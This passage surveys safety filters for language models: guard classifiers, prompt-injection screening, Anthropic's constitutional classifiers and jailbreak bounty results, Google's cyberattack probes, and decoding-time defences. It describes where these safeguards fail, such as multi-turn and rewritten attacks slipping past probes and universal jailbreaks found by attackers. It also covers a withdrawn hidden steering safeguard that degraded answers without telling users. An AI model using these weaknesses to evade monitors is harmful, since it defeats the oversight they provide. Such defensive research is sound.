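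This happens because reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. In one example, a model gave a harmless message a 9 percent chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99 percent at the end. When a harmless message gets the same score as an unsafe one, no threshold can separate them. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked even worse, and caught nothing on several test sets at the 1 percent limit. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the advantages of each.

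The result comes from fairly small models, and reasoning can still help. In Mistral's test of unfamiliar policies, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons, got the best score. The two kinds of guard can also work in sequence. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag relevant messages and a reasoning model to review them. If the filter in the example passed its 10,940 alarms to a second, more expensive guard with the same error rates, about 900 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, and the second guard would read only 1 percent of the traffic. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the guards' errors are independent, whereas a harmless message that one guard flags is more likely than average to be flagged by another.

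### Tool calls and hidden instructions

When a model uses tools, a filter can also check each command, such as one that deletes a file or makes a payment, before the program carries it out. A list of permitted commands is enough for simple cases. But whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the user asked for, so a guard needs the user's request as well as the command. Another filter can check what the tools send back, since a web page or document may contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack called prompt injection. Oblakov and colleagues tested fifteen guards on 4,417 English injection attempts, and the guards caught between 66 and 90 percent. The set contains no harmless text, so the test did not measure false alarms. A guard also can't stop an attack in a document that never passes through it. The guard itself may also follow the hidden instructions, a risk that Inan and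 colleagues acknowledged for Llama Guard.

### Words and intent

Recent text filters can largely distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that share their alarming vocabulary. This answers part of the main objection to text filters, which is that they have only the words to go on, while harm depends on what someone means to do. Oblakov and colleagues paired harmful Russian prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology. The largest Qwen3Guard flagged 3 percent of the harmless prompts and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones, while Shieldstral flagged 4 percent and missed 13 percent. When the researchers altered spelling and formatting, Qwen3Guard missed 15 percent of the harmful prompts and Shieldstral missed 24 percent, so both still depended partly on how the text was written.

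The objection is much stronger when the text doesn't reveal the intent. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about which medicines are dangerous together, and a filter that receives only the question must give both the same score, however it was trained. If five of every thousand people who ask it mean harm, the filter must either block the 995 who don't or let the five through.

People reading the same text don't reliably agree on whether it is harmful. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether an answer was harmful. Even a guard that learns the majority's labels perfectly will therefore seem wrong to some reasonable people.

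More context helps a guard if someone can supply it. Mistral AI notes that the same content may be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental health platform. A written policy can specify which kind of platform the guard is working for, but not who is making the request. Researchers have begun to test directly how well models take context into account. Nguyen and colleagues describe CASE-Bench, which compares models' judgements with people's as the circumstances of a request change.

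Checking the answer avoids some of the guesswork. The Qwen team found that labels vary less between test sets for answers than for prompts. But answers also need context, since "Yes, twice that amount would do it" could be about salt or poison. Oblakov and colleagues gave the guards each answer without its question, and the largest Qwen3Guard missed 26 percent of the harmful ones. That figure is rough because the set had only about 60 harmful answers. There was also no run that included the questions, so it is unclear how many of the misses came from leaving them out. Normally, only the company that runs the service has other evidence of intent, such as what the same account asked the day before.

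## What do leading developers run around their models?

Leading developers use the same kinds of filter as the makers of open guard models, but they aim the strongest ones at a few severe harms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers' main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need correct help with nearly all of them, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

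### From written rules to classifiers

The method starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules on what is and isn't allowed. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Unlike the principles in Constitutional AI, these rules are used to train separate filters rather than the model itself.

A model without refusal training writes prompts for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then has these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless material from contractors to limit false alarms. When a new threat appears, the team can add a rule and generate new examples.

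Two fine-tuned language models learn from this data. One classifies the prompt. The other scores, at every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Since one high score is enough to stop an answer, training gradually replaces the score at each token with the highest score so far.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten, even though an answer counted if it gave half the detail an unguarded model would. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, about 14 percent of attacks succeeded against refusal training alone. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding the answer classifier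 cut it to 0.5 percent. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable.

A later version had smaller classifiers, more rules about permitted content and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version lowered the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations (0.38 percent) and increased computation by 23.7 percent. That version covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues found that the improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74 percent of traffic when it had rules for all four kinds of weapon.

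Anthropic also let the public attack the system for a week in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### Judging the exchange as a whole

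Further testing found attacks whose harm was apparent only when the prompt and answer were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that judges the answer, as it is generated, alongside the prompt. This increased the computation needed for filtering by half. To reduce it, they screened exchanges with a classifier about a third the size and sent only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, a probe on the main model's activations replaced the smaller classifier.

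The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
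| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large, but the gain in safety is less certain because so few serious jailbreaks were counted. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would be one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. At the third design's rate, there would be one or none almost half the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty hunters didn't find one for the third design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

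Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new classifiers add about 1 percent to the computation for Claude Opus 4 and that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The table shows a smaller drop because, at the thresholds used in the new comparison, the older design already refused only 0.073 percent. Anthropic also describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, and some of the refused queries may have been harmful.

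### What a probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. If an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 1), with weights (1, −2, 0.5) and a constant of −3, the total would be 1.5 and the probability of harm would be 82 percent.

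The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the main model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the difference for Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work while an answer is still being written is harder. The labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often has a harmless opening. If two exchanges open identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50 percent throughout the opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position by

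$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score before σ turns it into a probability. A position with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The harmless opening therefore hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty.

About 1.4 percent of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeeded against the probe, close to the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. The two also disagreed with each other more than a pair of separate classifiers did, which makes them useful together. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system adds 55 percent of the probe's score to 45 percent of the classifier's.

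### Where Google's probes failed

Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens for that comparison. Google DeepMind tested probes on much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including long prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The table shows some of the error rates, in percent. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a classifier.

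| Input | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, highest smoothed score | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks rewritten by a model missed | 47.6 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
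| Harmless security talk over several turns flagged | 8.2 | 75.4 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The first probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its score over all tokens. If each token of a 100-token attack scores 5 and each token of the ordinary code around it scores −1, the average over a 900,000-token prompt is almost exactly −1. Using the highest smoothed score instead solves this problem but causes many more false alarms, because a long conversation has many places where harmless text could score high.

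Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It handles long prompts but misses a quarter of the attacks that unfold over several turns. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. Google used these findings when it put probes into the public versions of Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

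### What two stages cost

If the first stage adds a share $c_1$ to computing cost and sends a share *q* of traffic to a second stage that would add $c_2$ if it handled everything, the total is

$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

If a probe adds 1 percent to compute and sends 5 percent of traffic to a classifier that adds 25 percent, the two together add 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.25 percent, compared with 25 percent for the classifier alone. If the first stage is instead a small classifier that uses a third of the larger one's compute and sends on 10 percent of traffic, the total is 8.3 + 2.5 = 10.8 percent. The first stage accounts for most of that, which is why replacing it with a probe saved Anthropic so much compute.

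Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent 5.5 percent of queries (55,000 per million) to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent (500 per million) for refusal.

The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, because it only sees the prompts that the first stage flags. If a probe forwards 98 percent of attacks to a classifier that catches 95 percent of those, the system catches 93 percent. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging prompts. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their probe allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using Flash for all of them, although the margins of error were wide.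 The first stage of OpenAI's biology filter checks for the topic, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

### Which harms get their own safeguards

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and work on building frontier AI models. They add to its existing classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. When one of the new classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Businesses that use the model through its API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

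This fallback made Fable 5 about as capable as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, as intended. Anthropic acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner. In July it added a classifier against the jailbreak technique that had led the US government to restrict the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases, but that is weak evidence of how well it would block new techniques.

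The September card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no jailbreaks of critical severity. Anthropic also relaxed the rules to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 still scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Paddo adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the older fallback model, so that model's safeguards matter too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the same division, with cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos for verified organisations.

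OpenAI also has dedicated biology filters on its latest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. In SecureBio's tests, that model's production safeguards still worked when the model's own refusals failed. Google's best-documented safeguard is its set of cyberattack probes, but the published error rates come from test sets and don't show how the deployed probes perform.

Outsiders can't exactly repeat the tests by Sharma and colleagues, who say they left out parts of their method for security reasons, or Google's main probe tests, which use internal data. Anthropic's 0.05 percent refusal rate doesn't apply to Fable, because it comes from weapons classifiers on an earlier model, not from the broader cybersecurity filters.

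### Steering and decoding-time methods in released products

Anthropic listed steering as a possible method for a safeguard in a released product, but withdrew the safeguard within days. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the original Fable 5 system card, in which Anthropic said that the model would become less effective at frontier AI development through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". (The last of these trains only a small set of weights.) The wording doesn't show which of these methods Anthropic used. The safeguard was unusual because it was meant to slow rival developers rather than to stop a model from, say, explaining how to make a weapon.

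Users would not have known when this was happening. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but critics objected that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Willison (2026) noted on June 11 that Anthropic had apologised and told *Wired* it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The revised card replaces the hidden safeguard with the visible switch to an Opus model. Anthropic could instead have kept the steering and shown a notice. Without a notice, users may take a steered answer for the model's best effort, because it can look like an ordinary one.

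Anthropic and Google DeepMind's papers on their classifiers and probes don't describe any decoding-time method in a released product. Anthropic's answer classifier can stop an answer partway through, but it doesn't change which token the model writes next. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the classifier's signals to influence the choice of tokens. Developers withhold some details, so one of them may already be using such a method without saying so.

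## Can unsafe text be prevented while it is being written?

A classifier that stops an answer partway through leaves the user with a fragment. Decoding-time methods instead change which token comes next, or delete the last few tokens and have the model rewrite them, so that the answer can continue safely. In tests on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, several of these methods prevented most harmful answers, but leaving harmless answers unchanged has proved harder.

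Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, showed how badly this can go. They took Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and at every token subtracted the scores of a version without safeguards:

$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = z(x) - \alpha\, z_{\text{harmful}}(x)$$

Here *z* is the score of token *x*, and α sets the strength. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.3 to 6.6 percent. But the quality of answers that had needed no correction, measured by how often a judge prefers them to GPT-4o's, fell from 64.5 to almost zero. This happens because, at full strength, any token that both versions score equally gets a result of zero, whatever that score was. The two versions mostly agree on a harmless question, so nonsense words end up about as likely as sensible ones.

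### Comparison with a second model

An earlier method, *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem by intervening only at the start of an answer. The team noticed that even when a jailbreak works and "Sure" is by far the most likely first word, words such as "Sorry" are still among the top candidates. To make such words more likely, they created a safer copy of the model, called the expert. They had the original model answer 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to pick out the refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on those.

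For the first few tokens of an answer, both versions rank their candidates, and SafeDecoding considers only tokens near the top of both lists. If *p* is the original model's probability for a token and *q* is the expert's, the new probability is proportional to

$$p + \alpha\,(q - p)$$

Suppose a jailbroken model assigns a probability of 90 percent to "Sure" and 10 percent to "Sorry", while the expert assigns 5 and 95. With α, the weight on the expert, set to 0.9, "Sure" falls to 13.5 percent and "Sorry" rises to 86.5. On a harmless question the two models' probabilities should be close, so little changes. The original model writes everything after the first few tokens alone, and Xu and colleagues describe the added computation as negligible. But this also means that SafeDecoding strengthens the same few tokens that refusal training already protects.

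*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, reverses the comparison by using a harmful copy of the model to identify tokens to avoid. The method has two phases.

The first phase is a form of steering. The team wrote about 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions, safe answers to them, and one further question. They ran the prompts through the model, averaged the outputs of its most influential attention heads, and summed the averages into a single vector *v*. When the model answers a real question, SafeInfer adds half of this vector to the activation at layer 9:

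$$h'_9 = h_9 + 0.5\,v$$

The second phase changes the choice of tokens. The team fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. For each token, SafeInfer takes the larger of two probabilities, *m* from the steered model and *u* from the harmful copy. It rescales these so that they add up to 1, and subtracts almost all of the result from *m*:

$$C(x) = \frac{\max(m(x), u(x))}{\sum_y \max(m(y), u(y))}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = m(x) - 0.99\,C(x)$$

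If the steered model gives "Sorry" a probability of 40 percent and "Sure" 60 percent, and the harmful copy gives them 5 and 95 percent, then *C* is about 0.30 for "Sorry" and 0.70 for "Sure". The scores are 0.11 and −0.10, so "Sorry" ranks first. When the two models agree completely, *C* equals *m*, and every token's score is 1 percent of its original probability, so the order of the tokens doesn't change. This is why this subtraction does much less damage to harmless answers than the simpler one above.

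The table gives attack success rates in percent on three sets of plainly worded harmful requests. Self-CD (self-contrastive decoding) needs no second model because it runs the same model with and without a safety instruction and uses the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

| Method | Llama 2, HEx-PHI | Llama 2, AdvBench | Llama 2, TechHazardQA | Mistral, HEx-PHI | Mistral, AdvBench |
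|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.09 | 20.00 | 43.00 | 59.09 | 65.00 |
| SafeDecoding | 6.36 | 4.92 | 9.10 | not tested | not tested |
| Self-CD | 4.20 | 3.30 | 20.00 | 37.63 | 31.82 |
| SafeInfer, steering only | 23.64 | 14.62 | 45.57 | 49.09 | 54.23 |
| SafeInfer, token choice only | 5.45 | 1.92 | 8.85 | 36.36 | 22.31 |
| SafeInfer, both phases | 3.64 | 2.69 | 6.14 | 34.55 | 21.54 |

The token phase accounts for nearly all of the improvement in safety. Llama 2 did better on AdvBench with the token phase alone than with steering added, and steering by itself made it slightly worse on TechHazardQA. Even with the full method, Mistral still gave harmful answers to about a third of the HEx-PHI requests.

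The starting figures need some caution. On the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues got no harmful answers from the chat version of Llama 2, while Banerjee and colleagues report that 49 percent were harmful. The likely reason is that Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether an answer contained anything that raised ethical concerns, which is a much broader test than whether it helped with the request. Comparing the rows is still informative, but the size of the drop may be different under a stricter definition of harm.

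SafeInfer also caused little over-refusal. On XSTest, Llama 2's over-refusal rate rose from 17.8 to 20.1 percent, compared with 80.3 percent under SafeDecoding. SafeInfer runs two models of the same size for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. Banerjee and colleagues recovered some of the speed with speculative sampling, in which a smaller calculation drafts several tokens and the full one checks them together. SafeInfer needs complete access to the model, and whoever runs it must create and store a harmful copy, which would be a hazard if it leaked.

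One way to avoid the harmful copy is to run the same model under two learned prompts, one that encourages refusals and one that encourages compliance, and subtract the scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* to raise the average share of harmless answers from 71.4 to 92.4 percent across seven models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The two models with the most prior safety training gained only about 5 percentage points. The method still runs the model twice for each token.

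### A small expert and a running total

A small expert can guide a much larger model if both use the same vocabulary. Speculative safety-aware decoding (SSD), from 2025, does this and adjusts the strength of the correction as the larger model writes its answer. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) keeps SSD's experts, which have about one billion parameters, but changes the rule for when to use them.

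Their method measures how much the two models disagree about each token and keeps a running total:

$$v_t = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right) v_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_t(x) - q_t(x)|$$

The constant τ determines how quickly old disagreement fades. When the total reaches a threshold, the method corrects the current token with SafeDecoding's formula and resets the total. Suppose that half the total carries over each time and the threshold is 1. A steady disagreement of 0.6 produces totals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the method corrects the third token. A steady disagreement of 0.3 never takes the total above 0.6, so the method makes no corrections. The "single neuron" in the paper's title is this running total, which imitates a nerve cell that fires when its charge is high enough. It is a small calculation outside the model and is separate from the model's own neurons.

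In the "self-reflection" step, before the answer begins, the main model rates the request from 0 to 10 on severity, how actionable it is, signs of evasion, and whether it targets someone. If the combined score is above 5, every correction uses an α of 0.9. Otherwise α is 0.1, so a false alarm on a harmless request barely changes the token.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows attack success rates for an automated jailbreak and for answers that already contained ten harmful tokens, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

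| Model | Defence | Automated jailbreak | Ten harmful tokens in place | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 76 | 66.7 | 21.5 |
| Vicuna | SafeDecoding | 4 | 65.8 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna | SSD | 28 | 26.4 | 13.6 |
| Vicuna | Running total | 6 | 4.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 10 | 50.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | SafeDecoding | 8 | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | SSD | 4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Running total | 2 | 3.3 | 78.8 |
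| Qwen3 | None | 26 | 2.7 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3 | SafeDecoding | 16 | 11.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 | SSD | 22 | 0.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 | Running total | 8 | 0.9 | 93.3 |

SafeDecoding blocked nearly all the jailbreaks on Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, but was almost useless once an answer had started badly. Part of the difference comes from the experts. Shen and colleagues trained theirs using Qi and colleagues' method, in which the training examples begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The rule for intervening also matters. When Shen and colleagues gave SafeDecoding the same small expert, its failure rate on answers that already began with ten harmful tokens dropped from 52.4 to 14.9 percent on Llama 3.1, but only from 65.8 to 53.9 percent on Vicuna.

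Qwen3, the newest of the three, had much less room for improvement. The running total reduced its jailbreak success rate from 26 to 8 percent, but Qwen3 also properly answered fewer of the requests in FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. That share fell from 60 to 45 percent.

In a speed test on only 50 prompts, the new method wrote 17.8 tokens per second and SSD wrote 17.0. The paper reports no speed for the undefended model. Keeping a running total doesn't avoid the main source of extra computation, because the method must run the expert at every token to measure disagreement, even when it changes nothing. The expert and the model must also share a vocabulary, which mostly limits an expert to models of its own family.

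### Guidance by a value function

Disagreement between two models is only an indirect sign of danger. A value function estimates the probability that an answer will end up safe, given the question and the text so far. The Qwen team approximated this probability by having models continue answers from each token to find where harm began. This is far too slow to do while a user waits, so decoding-time methods usually train a small network to predict the result from the model's activations.

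Several methods use the value *V(x)* of the text after adding token *x* to reweight the model's probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\lambda V(x)}$$

A larger λ favours safe tokens more strongly. ARGS ("alignment as reward-guided search", 2024) takes the most likely candidates and picks the one with the highest *p(x) + wV(x)*, where *w* is a weight. It can use other measures of quality in place of *V*. Immune and ETA, two defences for models that take images, also guide the text as the model writes it.

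Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, proposed a simpler rule. Their method drops every token whose value is below a threshold *c* and rescales the rest:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/Z & \text{if } V(x) \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *Z* is the total probability of the tokens that remain. The table compares reweighting and filtering on three made-up tokens.

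| Token | Original probability | Value | Reweighted, λ = 3 | Filtered, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 18% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 72% | 75% |
| C | 10% | 0.6 | 10% | 25% |

For token A, reweighting gives 0.6 × *e*^0.6, or 1.09. The acceptable tokens, B and C, come to 4.46 and 0.60, so the dangerous token A still has a 1.09 in 6.16 chance of being chosen, or almost one in five. Reweighting also makes B seven times as likely as C, instead of three times. Filtering removes A and keeps the original ratio of B to C. With these numbers, ARGS would always pick B if *w* were above about 0.43.

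Mistakes in the value function also affect the two rules differently. If it wrongly rates A at 0.4 instead of 0.2, reweighting raises A's probability to 28 percent, while filtering still excludes A. But if it rates C at 0.45 instead of 0.6, filtering excludes C, while reweighting only lowers C's probability to 6 percent. Filtering is therefore more robust when most tokens are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and less robust when many are near the threshold.

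### A limit on needless interventions

The main attraction of the filter is that its designers can limit how often it interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If *s* is the probability, before the model writes anything, that its answer to a prompt will be safe, then

$$P(\text{value ever falls below } c \mid \text{answer would be safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\; E\!\left[\frac{1-s}{s}\right]$$

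where *E* is the average over prompts whose answers turn out safe. The proof follows the odds of harm, (1 − *V*)/*V*, as the answer grows. Among answers that end safely, these odds stay the same on average from one token to the next, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, states that such a quantity has at most a one in *k* chance of ever reaching *k* times its starting level.

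Suppose *s* is 0.9 for every prompt, so the odds of harm start at 1 to 9. The value falls below 0.5 only if the odds rise above 1 to 1, nine times the starting level. This happens to at most one safe answer in nine, or 11 percent. With a threshold of 0.2, the odds would have to rise 36-fold, so the limit is under 3 percent.

The proof requires a perfect value function, because only the true probabilities behave like a fair game. A learned estimate might drop whenever the word "poison" appears, even in advice about keeping poison away from children. The estimate could then fall below the threshold on far more safe answers than the formula allows.

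Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold by experiment. They let the model answer held-out prompts without interference, keep the safe answers, and record the lowest estimated value each one reached. A filter would have interfered with exactly those answers whose lowest value was below its threshold, so the team picks the highest threshold that keeps the number of such answers within a set limit. With 860 safe answers and a limit of 5 percent, the filter may interfere with at most 42, slightly under 5 percent to allow for the limited sample.

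This guarantee holds however bad the estimate is, provided that future safe answers come from the same mix of prompts as the held-out ones. It does not cover how many harmful answers the filter will miss. A bad estimate gives low values to many safe answers, which forces the threshold down and lets more harmful answers through.

In practice, the filter rarely intervened under a strict limit. The table shows results on prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset on which the unfiltered model gave harmless answers 84 percent of the time.

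| Limit on needless interventions (%) | Harmless answers (%) | Helpful answers (%) | Answers left unchanged (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 61.7 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 57.4 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 44.7 |

A limit of 5 percent produced no measurable gain in safety. The limit had to be 45 percent to prevent more than half of the harmful answers, and at that level the filter altered most answers in some way. The rival methods in the study altered every answer. Some of the loss in helpfulness was intended, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful. But filtering can also make an answer more harmful. In one example, the unfiltered model declined to help with making a petrol bomb, while the filtered one began to describe the bomb's components.

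On HH-RLHF, 93.5 percent of answers were harmless with filtering and 90.5 percent with reweighting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 93.5 and 79.5 percent. These results probably overstate filtering's advantage. To match the two methods on a theoretical condition, the team set λ to 0.2, the mildest of the five settings it tried, at which reweighting favours a perfectly safe token over a certainly harmful one by only 22 percent. The same Llama model labelled the value function's training data and judged the final answers, so the filter may have learned some of that model's quirks.

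Filtering adds fairly little computation at moderate settings because the program draws one token first and tries others only if that one fails. At the most aggressive setting, it was about a third slower than at the mildest. Filtering requires access to the model's activations, control over its token choices, and a trained value function. Training the value function for HH-RLHF used 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The team tested the method on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma 4 model.

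### What safety is worth in helpfulness

A safety value function can't tell which of two safe answers is more useful. Developers can combine a score for helpfulness with one for harm, but they usually choose the balance by hand. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit on average harm. Their score is

$$\text{helpfulness} - \mu \times \text{harm}$$

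where μ works like a price. If one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, and another scores 1 and 0.5, the first wins when harm is free. At a price of 0.6 they score 0.2 and 0.7, so the second wins. Average harm can only fall or stay level as the price rises. The team can therefore sample answers to a small set of prompts and quickly search for the lowest price that keeps harm within the limit. For one Llama model with three billion parameters, the price was 0.6.

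The calculation is exact when a program chooses among complete answers, but it is only a rule of thumb for choosing single tokens, because a token's correct probability depends on every way the answer could continue. Consistent with this, picking the best of several complete answers gave the best balance of any method that left the model's weights unchanged. Dedicated scoring models rated all the token-by-token methods less helpful than the model they started from. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the poor results of one such method, ARGS, to its judging fragments with a scoring model trained on complete answers. A method with a value function trained on fragments did better.

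Safe RLHF, which trains the model with a helpfulness score and a harm score, still gave the best balance overall. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing the harm penalty hardly affected the results of choosing among complete answers. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. Writing several complete answers also multiplies the computation, and the user can't see any text until all of them are finished. The main tests used models with three billion parameters, but the calculated penalty also kept harm within the limit in a check on a model with eight billion.

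### Going back and writing again

A program can also wait for unsafe text to appear, delete it before the user sees it, and have the model try again. RAIN (2023) has the model evaluate its own text and rewind when necessary. CARE, which Hu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses a separate guard model to check the text.

CARE holds the most recent tokens, 40 in the main tests, in a buffer hidden from the user. After every 20 new tokens, the guard checks the question and the whole answer so far. If it finds nothing wrong, the oldest tokens in the buffer go to the user as new ones arrive. Someone who asks a harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process, would normally notice only a short delay at the start. If the guard finds unsafe text, the program empties the buffer, returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier and has it try again, up to five times.

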